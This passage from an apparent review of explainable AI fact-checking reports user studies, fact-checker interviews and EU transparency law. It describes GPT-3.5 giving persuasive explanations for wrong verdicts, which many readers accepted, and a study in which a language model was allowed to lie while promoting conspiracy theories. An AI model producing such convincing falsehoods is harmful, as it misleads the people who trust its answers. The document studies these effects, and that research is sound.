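These findings are compatible. As an invented example, suppose 60% of people agree with the verdict on each of two stories. If explanations change this to 90% on one story and 30% on the other, average agreement with the verdict is still 60%, but people now agree with each other much more. Participants' preferences were also polarised, so no single type of explanation suited everyone.

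Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared written explanations with the passages they were based on. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims were hard because other crowdworkers had written them from Wikipedia to fool people. GPT-3.5 read the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote a short explanation with a verdict. Its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

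| What people saw besides the claim | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right (%) | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 49 |
| The ten paragraphs | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| The paragraphs and the explanation | 87 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 |

Over all claims, people were 73% accurate with the paragraphs, 74% with GPT-3.5's explanation and 59% with neither. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation agreed with it 65% of the time and were less accurate than people with no help. People who read the explanation would also have been slightly more accurate overall if they had accepted every verdict.

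People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it. When people caught a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim, deliberately worded oddly, was that the American statesman Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled the claim false, but its explanation placed his death in Massachusetts and his grave in the Bronx.

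Adding the paragraphs to the explanation raised people's accuracy on claims with wrong verdicts from 35% to 43%, but the difference is not statistically significant with 16 people per group. People spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they seem to have read the paragraphs. They still did worse on these claims than people who had read only the paragraphs.

### Evidence one click away

Warren and colleagues expected that explanations of uncertainty would make people more careful than ordinary justifications would. Their 208 participants saw a claim, a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a certainty figure and an explanation, and could click to open two excerpts of evidence in the same window. About a third of the participants got CLUE explanations of the model's uncertainty, a third got explanations that justified the verdict, and the rest got a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the certainty.

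Everyone saw the same eight claims from DRUID, which covered every combination of a "true" or "false" verdict, a right or wrong verdict, and high or low certainty. For example, the model wrongly predicted "true" with 73% certainty for "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics". For each claim, people chose either "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research" and ticked the information they had based their decision on.

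| Measure | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right (%) | 71.4 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong (%) | 32.1 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Good decisions (%) | 69.6 | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| People who opened all the evidence (%) | 55 | 57 | 83 |
| Decisions based on the evidence (%) | 64.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 |
| Decisions based on the explanation (%) | 59.5 | 61.4 | 34.4 |
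| Confidence in the decision (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Trust in the system (10–50) | 33.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |

The "good decisions" row, which follows from the first two, counts cases where readers used a correct prediction or asked for more research on a wrong one. The type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance, confidence or trust. The uncertainty explanations produced the least over-reliance, 7 points below the verdict explanations, but the researchers chose the sample size to detect medium effects and could have missed a small one.

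People used the evidence most often, in 67.8% of all decisions, followed by the explanation (51.8%), the verdict (41.1%), the certainty (31.0%) and their own knowledge (20.3%). All but three of the 208 people opened at least one excerpt. Fewer people opened everything when they had a real explanation, presumably because it quoted the excerpts and saved them some reading.

People in the control group ticked "AI explanation" for 34% of their decisions, although their explanations contained nothing new. They rated these explanations 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.98 for the uncertainty explanations and 5.12 for the verdict explanations. Usefulness ratings are therefore a poor measure of how much an explanation contributes.

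People who trusted the system more also followed it more (a correlation of 0.43), used its explanations somewhat more (0.26) and used the evidence somewhat less (−0.29). The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and following the system within each of the three groups. These can't be right, because they could not combine into a positive correlation of 0.43 when average trust hardly differed between the groups. They average −0.29, the same as the overall correlation between trust and use of evidence, so they probably belong to that analysis.

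The version of the study in Sun's thesis also reports that people followed the system in 50% of the decisions for which they used the evidence and 64% of the others. This difference does not prove that reading evidence makes people more critical, because people who already doubted a verdict may have been more likely to check it. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Every participant also had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much people would have over-relied on the system without it.

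### How the set-up affects the result

In a pilot with three people, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. The participants read the evidence and largely ignored the system. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the prediction, to direct attention to the system, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. The pilot suggests that participants would have relied on the evidence even more under the original question, so the change of question probably doesn't explain why the evidence dominated.

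The change matters more for over-reliance. Participants face no penalty for choosing "Do more research", and someone who always chooses it never over-relies, even without spotting any errors. A reader who can't decide about the tea bags will choose it, whereas in the experiment by Si and colleagues the same reader would have to guess and would agree with the wrong verdict about half the time. The 36% average for wrong predictions is therefore not comparable with their 65%. The option is realistic for a journalist, who can make another phone call, but less so for someone glancing at a verdict on a phone.

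The certainty figure could not help readers tell correct predictions from wrong ones, because half of the predictions at each certainty level were wrong by design. People still used 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. The instructions described the figure as confidence that the verdict was correct, but it was calculated from the entropy of the model's probabilities. Two verdicts had certainties of 31% and 29%, which can't be the probabilities of the chosen verdicts, because the most likely of three labels always has a probability of at least 33%. A reader who saw "False, 31% certainty" could reasonably have concluded that the claim was probably true.

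The evidence was also unusually easy to use. For each of the four wrong verdicts, an excerpt contained a sentence that contradicts it. The tea bag evidence includes "Yes, but not all tea bags". Another claim was that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain without a rainbow armband at Euro 2020. The system called it true, but an excerpt describes him as "among many other captains who wore normal armbands". Several excerpts come from articles that had already checked the claim, which Glockner and colleagues call leaked evidence. A reader could catch the errors by reading at most a few hundred words.

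The researchers removed the names of the sources so that familiar outlets would not sway people, and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants complained that it was hard to trust excerpts without knowing their sources. Some tried to judge a source's quality from its style, and found excerpts with statistics more credible. Some excerpts still revealed where they came from. One tea bag excerpt begins "At ORGANIC INDIA, we believe in plastic-free tea bags", and the other promotes a rival tea seller, so both came from companies with a reason to emphasize the plastic in other brands.

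Judging sources is often the hardest part of checking a claim. For the claim that solar panels drain the sun, a reader has to decide whether to believe National Report or IFLScience, and could not do so if told to treat both as reliable. The experiment shows that people read short excerpts placed close at hand and can often use them to reject a verdict the excerpts contradict. It does not test what people do when the evidence itself is misleading.

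Showing the names of sources might have changed how people used the evidence. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which links to sources reduced over-reliance, even though participants clicked on them only 22–28% of the time. They suggest that the sources' credibility had more effect than their contents.

### Passages against explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied only the supporting information they gave participants. The 162 participants checked answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had asked the model for plausible mistakes and edited the results. One group could open the full article, one saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and one saw an explanation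 by GPT-OSS-20B but not the article.

| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Answers accepted (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| Right answers accepted (%, estimated) | 91 | 84 | 98 |
| Wrong answers accepted (%, estimated) | 26 | 19 | 60 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

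The two estimated rows were calculated in the same way as for the hotel reviews. The differences in overall accuracy are not statistically significant, but people who read explanations made a different kind of mistake. They accepted nearly every answer, though 30% of the answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues confirm that this group was significantly worse at detecting wrong answers. People who saw paragraphs erred slightly in the other direction and rejected more right answers than either of the other groups.

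People trusted the explanations about as much as the article or the paragraphs, rating all three between 5.5 and 5.7. But the explanations raised their trust in the system that had supplied the answers. In effect, people were judging one model by explanations from another, which had been prompted to justify the answer it was given. Instead, it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations, so a model that always complied might have misled people more often.

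When the answer was a simple fact such as a location, the kind of support made no difference to people's accuracy. For lists and summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the explanation. Their accuracy with the three paragraphs fell in between and was not significantly different from their accuracy with the article. Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to check a summary. CredEye's four-sentence snippets have the same limit, since they may leave out a qualification from elsewhere in the article.

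### Evidence for and against

In the experiments so far, the system usually gives an answer and then gives reasons for it, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend". Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, instead proposes evaluative AI. The system gives the evidence for and against each possible answer, without necessarily recommending one, and the user decides.

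One way to implement this is the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis:

weight = ln(probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search finds a rebuttal by a physicist for 6% of true claims and 60% of false ones. The weight of such a rebuttal is ln(0.06/0.60), or −2.30. If the search finds blog posts repeating the claim for 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones, their weight is +0.47. If it finds both kinds of evidence for a claim and they are independent, the weights add up to −1.83 in log-odds. A claim that was equally likely to be true or false beforehand now has a 0.14 probability of being true. A conventional tool would display "false" and the rebuttal, while an evaluative one would display both items with their weights and no verdict.

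*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies this to images of skin lesions and shows users evidence for and against each of several diagnoses. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach in experiments with people. Participants who used it made more accurate decisions and relied on the system less than those who got a recommendation or only an explanation. Their under-reliance was slightly higher than that of participants who got a recommendation.

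CredEye shows only snippets that agree with its verdict, so a flipped verdict replaces them all. In a display showing evidence from both sides, a small change in one article's score would alter only one item. Readers would also still see the passages that could expose a wrong verdict.

Si and colleagues tested a version of the two-sided approach, in which GPT-3.5 argued first that the claim was true and then that it was false. Readers' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% when it was right. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, so overall accuracy works out to roughly 69%, lower than with the ordinary explanation or the ten paragraphs. By the same figures, two-sided arguments would beat the ordinary explanation only if the model were right less than 60% of the time.

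A likely reason is that the model had to argue both for and against each claim, whether or not the claim was true. One claim was that Joe Torre ranks third for wins among baseball managers, with 2,326. The argument against it correctly gave his rank as fifth, while the argument for it repeated "third" as if Wikipedia supported it. For the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons and only one spacecraft has visited it, the refuting argument was that Neptune's 14 moons contradict "more than 13". An obvious error like this helps readers judge the claim, but they get no such help when a false argument is fluent. In 42% of their written reasons, people said they had decided based on which side was more convincing.

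This is risky because a language model can argue well for a falsehood. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could shift belief substantially in both directions, and the study found no consistent advantage for the truth. People even rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. But large changes of mind were more common when it argued against the conspiracy, and later corrections undid the false persuasion. The result applies only loosely to fact-checking displays because a conversation is more persuasive than a pair of short paragraphs.

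A tool that shows both sides of a claim would therefore do better to use real passages than model-written arguments. It would also need to show how credible each passage is. Otherwise, a reader who sees National Report in one column and IFLScience in the other might think the solar claim is an open question.

The other drawback is effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation, and that the approach suits decisions where someone is accountable and has time. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions at scale. Someone checking one claim before a vote might read both columns, but a person scrolling through a hundred posts probably won't.

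### Why the results conflict

Here are the shares of wrong outputs that people accepted in some of these experiments:

| Experiment and display | Outputs that were wrong (%) | What people could check | Wrong outputs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, coloured words | 13 | Nothing | about 74 |
| Si and colleagues, explanation | 22 | Nothing | 65 |
| Si and colleagues, explanation and paragraphs | 22 | Ten paragraphs | 57 |
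| Irons and colleagues, explanation | 30 | Nothing | about 60 |
| Irons and colleagues, paragraphs | 30 | Three paragraphs | about 19 |
| Warren and colleagues, verdict explanation | 50 | Two excerpts | 39 |

Being able to check a claim helps readers only if checking is easy. The ten paragraphs in that experiment were about 188 words each, nearly 1,900 words in total, and verifying a claim took at least two separate sentences from Wikipedia. The two excerpts about tea bags or armbands were much shorter and contained the answer.

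It also matters whether the explanation exposes a mistake. For the tea bags, the verdict explanation made a good case for the wrong verdict, arguing that most brands contain plastic, "making the exposure to microplastics nearly universal". The uncertainty explanation quoted the sentence "Yes, but not all tea bags" and said it contradicted the claim, so a reader could see the problem without opening the evidence. People who saw uncertainty explanations had the lowest over-reliance in the experiment, though the difference was not significant.

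The systems' error rates also differ. Among the displays with explanations or coloured words, people tended to accept fewer wrong outputs where the system was wrong more often, though not in every comparison. Participants who see a system fail on half of the claims may become more suspicious than those who see it succeed nearly every time. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways. The error rate also cannot be the only cause, because the two groups in the experiment by Irons and colleagues both faced 30% wrong answers, and one accepted three times as many of them as the other.

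The system's error rate also determines whether the explanation or the full article gives better overall accuracy, even if people keep accepting right and wrong answers at the rates estimated from that experiment. The full article does better when the system is right 70% of the time, but the explanation does better above about 82%, because there are fewer wrong answers to miss. If the system were right 95% of the time, 50 of every 1,000 answers would be wrong. People with the explanation would accept about 30 of these and reject about 18 right answers, while people with the full article would accept about 13 and reject about 86. Studies that report only average accuracy would therefore favour the explanation, although it lets more than twice as many errors through.

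## What fact-checkers and the law require of an automated verdict

Unlike the readers in these experiments, professional fact-checkers have to publish the verdicts they accept, so a verdict they cannot defend is of little use to them.

### A newsroom trial in 2019

An early trial at the BBC gave mixed results. Miranda, Nogueira and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room*, built a system that searched a large collection of news articles and kept about 25 sentences per claim. A classifier trained on FEVER then labelled each sentence as supporting the claim, refuting it or merely related to it ("other"). Eleven journalists entered 67 claims. For each claim they saw up to five sentences of each kind in three columns, with an overall verdict underneath, and they marked what the system had got right:

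| What the journalists judged | "Supports" (%) | "Refutes" (%) | "Other" (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence was relevant | 71 | 69 | 49 | 59 |
| Sentence had the right label | 48 | 27 | 70 | 58 |
| Overall verdict was right | 56 | 26 | 31 | 42 |

The paper's abstract gives the system's accuracy as 58%, but this figure is for the labels on single sentences. The overall verdict was right for only 42% of the claims. The "other" column also raises the 58%. Only about 41% of the sentences that the system offered as evidence for or against a claim had the right label.

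Current language models classify evidence much more accurately, but the journalists asked for more than accuracy. They wanted the system to check present-tense claims against current events, and claims about a past date against that period. They also wanted to see how the results for a claim had changed over time. They called the system helpful despite its mistakes.

### How fact-checkers work

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, asked ten professional fact-checkers to talk through a claim they had recently checked. The interviewees worked in eight countries, including Poland, Nigeria, India and Argentina, and had two to twelve years of experience. The interviews were held in English in June and July 2024 and lasted about an hour each. Ten people are too few to show how common a view is, but the last two interviews raised no new themes, and earlier studies also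 found that fact-checkers around the world work in similar ways.

The interviewed fact-checkers choose claims from trending posts or tips from the public, often in an editorial meeting. Most of the work is then finding evidence. They look for primary sources, such as court documents, raw data or the person who first made the claim. A Ukrainian journalist avoids citing news reports because "media will provide interpretation". A Polish journalist checks whether a report's method is sound and whether its data cover the right period. When no document settles the question, they contact experts.

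Colleagues then review the verdict, and one interviewee recalled redoing one story's checks about seven times. The published article links to the sources so that readers can repeat each step. Some interviewees avoid paid tools for detecting manipulated images because their readers could not use them.

CredEye and DeClarE do little of this, and the articles they rely on are mostly other people's reporting.

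### What they want explained

The interviewees needed different explanations at each stage:

| Stage | What AI tools do | What an explanation should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing claims | Monitor social media, filter and rank claims | Search keywords, and the features that made the tool pick the claim |
| Finding evidence | Research a topic, locate photos, recognise faces, detect bots | Search terms, sources checked, relevance of the evidence, credibility of the sources |
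| Deciding the verdict | Detect manipulated media and misinformation | Evidence used, path of reasoning, sources of uncertainty |
| Writing it up | Edit, summarise and draft text | Search terms, enough detail to repeat the check, and more or less detail depending on the verdict and context |

Most interviewees didn't care how the tools for choosing claims worked, since a poor suggestion does little harm. A Nigerian journalist had learned from experience that one tool picks sentences with figures and words like "highest" or "best", and this was enough for him to use it.

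Fact-checkers were much more demanding about verdicts. Several could not interpret confidence scores, and one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" A Polish fact-checker said a bare percentage would make him more sceptical. He wanted reasons, such as a warning that the system was only 70% sure because the author of a key report had often had papers retracted. CLUE comes closer to giving such reasons than a plain score does, but it does not assess who wrote the passages it compares.

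A technically complete explanation would not help. One tool came with a 20-page paper on deep learning, which an American journalist with some technical skill could not understand. She would rather have read that the tool had searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months and filtered them by certain keywords.

The interviewees disagreed about how faithfully an explanation must reflect the tool's inner workings. Some would accept a mismatch if readers could follow the explanation. Others thought a large mismatch would make the explanation unreliable, and the American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". The fact-checkers' own articles are also incomplete records, because they present often chaotic research as a straight path.

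An explanation that cites a page in a database is useful to a fact-checker even if the model never used that page, because the fact-checker can look it up. But the explanation does not show when the tool is likely to fail, so seven of the ten interviewees also wanted to know who had built a tool and what training data they had used. Those who worked with African accents or languages other than English had already found that many tools worked badly for them.

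Meeting these requests may not lead to better decisions. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which written explanations helped laypeople, but not journalists, spot false information.

### The eight criteria of 2020

Researchers had drawn up their own list before anyone asked fact-checkers. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, proposed eight criteria for good explanations. They took seven from general work on explaining machine learning and added impartiality, which they drew from writing on journalism. They then compared ten systems with the list, counting whether each system addressed a criterion at all, not how well. The last column shows what the interviews add:

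| Criterion | Meaning | Systems that address it (of 10) | Support in the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Offers a correction or a next step | 0 | Not listed as supported |
| Causal | Uses a causal model of how inputs lead to the verdict | 0 | Yes, in a looser sense |
| Coherent | Fits natural laws and what the user already knows | 3 | Yes |
| Context-full | Appears with the claim and its context | 10 | Yes |
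| Interactive | Lets the user give feedback | 2 | Not listed as supported |
| Impartial | Is free of the biases in the evidence | 2 | Yes |
| Parsimonious | Contains nothing redundant | 7 | Partly |
| Chronological | Reflects when someone made the claim and what people knew then | 0 | Not listed as supported |

Warren and colleagues call the support "limited", and for causality it is weaker than the table suggests, because Kotonya and Toni require a full causal model while the interviewees only wanted the explanation to follow logical reasoning. Parsimony can conflict with the wish to repeat every step, and Warren and colleagues would not leave out necessary details for brevity.

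Two of the three unlisted criteria have some support. The interviewees wanted a system to show what information is missing so that they could ask an expert for it, which supports the criterion about next steps. The BBC journalists' requests about dates support the chronological criterion.

Some of the ratings are debatable. Kotonya and Toni do not consider attention-based explanations coherent because they are "non-deterministic", but a trained network such as DeClarE normally gives the same attention weights each time it processes the same text. Jain and Wallace's experiments are a better reason to doubt these explanations.

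The interviews added requirements that are not on the list. An explanation should let the reader verify the evidence and repeat the process, and should point out uncertainty and gaps in the information.

### CredEye's screen measured against these requirements

CredEye does best on sources, since its snippets give a fact-checker text to read and judge. But its trustworthiness scores apply to whole websites, so they don't show whether the author of a particular article had good data. For the claim that solar panels drain the sun, passages that call the story satirical are second-hand evidence. A fact-checker would want the original National Report page and a physicist's answer.

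The steps are only partly replicable. Popat published the formulas and made the Snopes data available, so another developer could build a similar system. But a user can't retrace a particular verdict, because the screen shows only some of the articles behind the score and the same search may return different pages the next day.

PolitiFact bases its rulings on when someone made a statement and what information was available then, and it considers the comments before and after the statement. CredEye does not prompt users for the date of a claim, who made it or what else they said.

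CredEye leaves out contrary evidence by design. The BBC system's three columns were better at including it, although the labels were often wrong. A Nigerian interviewee said that when his team cannot settle a claim, it publishes all the evidence and lets readers decide.

CredEye shows uncertainty only as a score and gives no reason for it. It also has no verdict for claims the evidence cannot settle. Some interviewees drop such claims, while others publish them as unverifiable because "the lack of information is also information".

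Kotonya and Toni count CredEye as interactive because its screen has feedback buttons. These let a user disagree with a verdict but not check it.

### When a platform must give reasons

European Union law requires much less than the fact-checkers do, and mostly of other organisations. For example, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires hosting services to explain some of their decisions. These services, such as social networks, store content for their users. If a service restricts a user's post because the post is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must send that user a statement of reasons.

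Logora's *Statement of reasons* lists the contents of such a statement as the decision, its legal or contractual ground, the facts behind it, any use of automated means and the ways to appeal. The text of the article in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* also requires the service to explain why the post breaks the law or the rule in question.

Suppose National Report posts its solar story on a social network, and the network runs a classifier like CredEye on it:

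- If the network shows the post to fewer people because its terms forbid misinformation, it owes National Report a statement of reasons. This must mention the classifier if the network used it to find the post or make the decision, but need not include the score, the snippets or the weights.
- If the network only puts a "false" label next to the post, Article 17 probably does not apply, because the label does not restrict the post. A warning that covers the post until the reader clicks on it would be harder to classify.
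- If a reader types the claim into a separate website such as CredEye, nobody has restricted a post, so nobody owes anyone a statement.

In the first case, the statement goes to the author of the post. Article 17 does not give readers who see the label a right to one. Anyone can search a public database of these statements, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that very large platforms had to contribute first, and that other online platforms, except micro and small enterprises, had to do so from 17 February 2024.

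One of the Polish interviewees similarly thought that a tool that marked posts true or false without explaining why would amount to censorship, and that even a simple explanation would be better than none.

### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendment

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask the organisation that made the decision what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

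These systems are listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. If the police used a tool like CredEye to assess the reliability of evidence in a criminal case, it could count as high-risk. Annex III does not list public websites for checking rumours.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

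The amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone Article 86, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the text does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so people probably cannot make much use of Article 86 before December 2027.

The transparency duties in Article 50 are broader, and some of them can reach fact-checking tools. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply them, although they are not binding. Here are the duties that matter most for a tool that scores or labels claims:

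| Provision | Duty | Applies from | Public fact-checking website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Art. 17 | Give reasons to a user whose content the service restricts | 17 February 2024, earlier for very large platforms | Not covered |
| AI Act, Art. 50(1) | Tell people that they are interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 | Covers chatbots, probably not a search that returns a score |
| AI Act, Art. 50(2) | Put a machine-readable mark on generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Covers written explanations by a model, not copied snippets |
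| AI Act, Art. 50(4) | Label published AI text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 | Covers text that the site publishes without human review |
| AI Act, Art. 86 | Explain decisions based on high-risk AI | 2 August 2026, but see above | Not covered |

It is not entirely clear whether Article 50(1) covers CredEye. The guidelines exclude AI that searches for and retrieves information without generating or modifying content, and most of what CredEye does fits that description. But under the guidelines a single question and answer can also count as an interaction, and CredEye answers with a verdict of its own. A system that uses a language model to converse with the user is much more clearly covered, unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI.

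Article 50 does not require a tool to show evidence, give reasons or state how often it is wrong. A website could comply by stating that an AI system produced the verdict "false". The European Commission says one purpose of the first duty is to avoid over-reliance. In the experiments on readers, people knew that a verdict came from a machine and still accepted many of the wrong ones, so this information alone may not do much to reduce over-reliance.

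Fact-checkers who use AI to draft or summarise articles, as some of the interviewees did, also have to consider Article 50(4). They need not label the text if a competent person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to the guidelines, the review must at least include checking the facts, so correcting the grammar or having another AI system check the text is not enough. The exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

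### AI verdicts on X

Many people now see automated verdicts on social networks. On X, users can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies publicly, usually with a short answer in prose. Unlike CredEye, it normally shows no credibility score or table of sources with trust ratings. If the reply links to its sources, readers can check the answer against them, but the reply does not record what Grok searched for or rejected.

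The duties depend on where the answer appears. The European Commission lists AI bots on social networks among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. It does not count a news summary as published if only the person who prompted the chatbot can see it. A public reply about an election claim can reach anyone who opens the thread, so it seems to fall under the labelling duty in Article 50(4), although the same answer in a private chat would not. An account that is clearly named and marked as a chatbot may already satisfy that duty.

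X also has Community Notes, in which volunteers add context to posts. A note becomes visible to everyone only if enough contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful. In July 2025, X announced a pilot to let outside developers connect AI programs that write notes. People would still do the rating, and X said it would mark the AI-written notes. Notes normally link to a source, so readers can check the evidence more easily than with an unsourced reply.

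The raters probably don't count as human review under the AI Act. The guidelines require people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to examine the text, and someone to hold editorial responsibility, whereas the volunteers only vote on whether a note is helpful. The label therefore matters, but it is less clear who must provide it. The duty falls on whoever uses the AI system to produce the text, except in purely personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist's note-writing program might be exempt. A platform that only distributes other people's AI text has no labelling duty under Article 50(4), though the Commission encourages it to preserve existing labels.

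Community Notes is unusually open about how it chooses which notes to show. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code, so an outsider can rerun the selection. The published data do not show how an AI program that wrote a note found its sources, or what evidence it left out.
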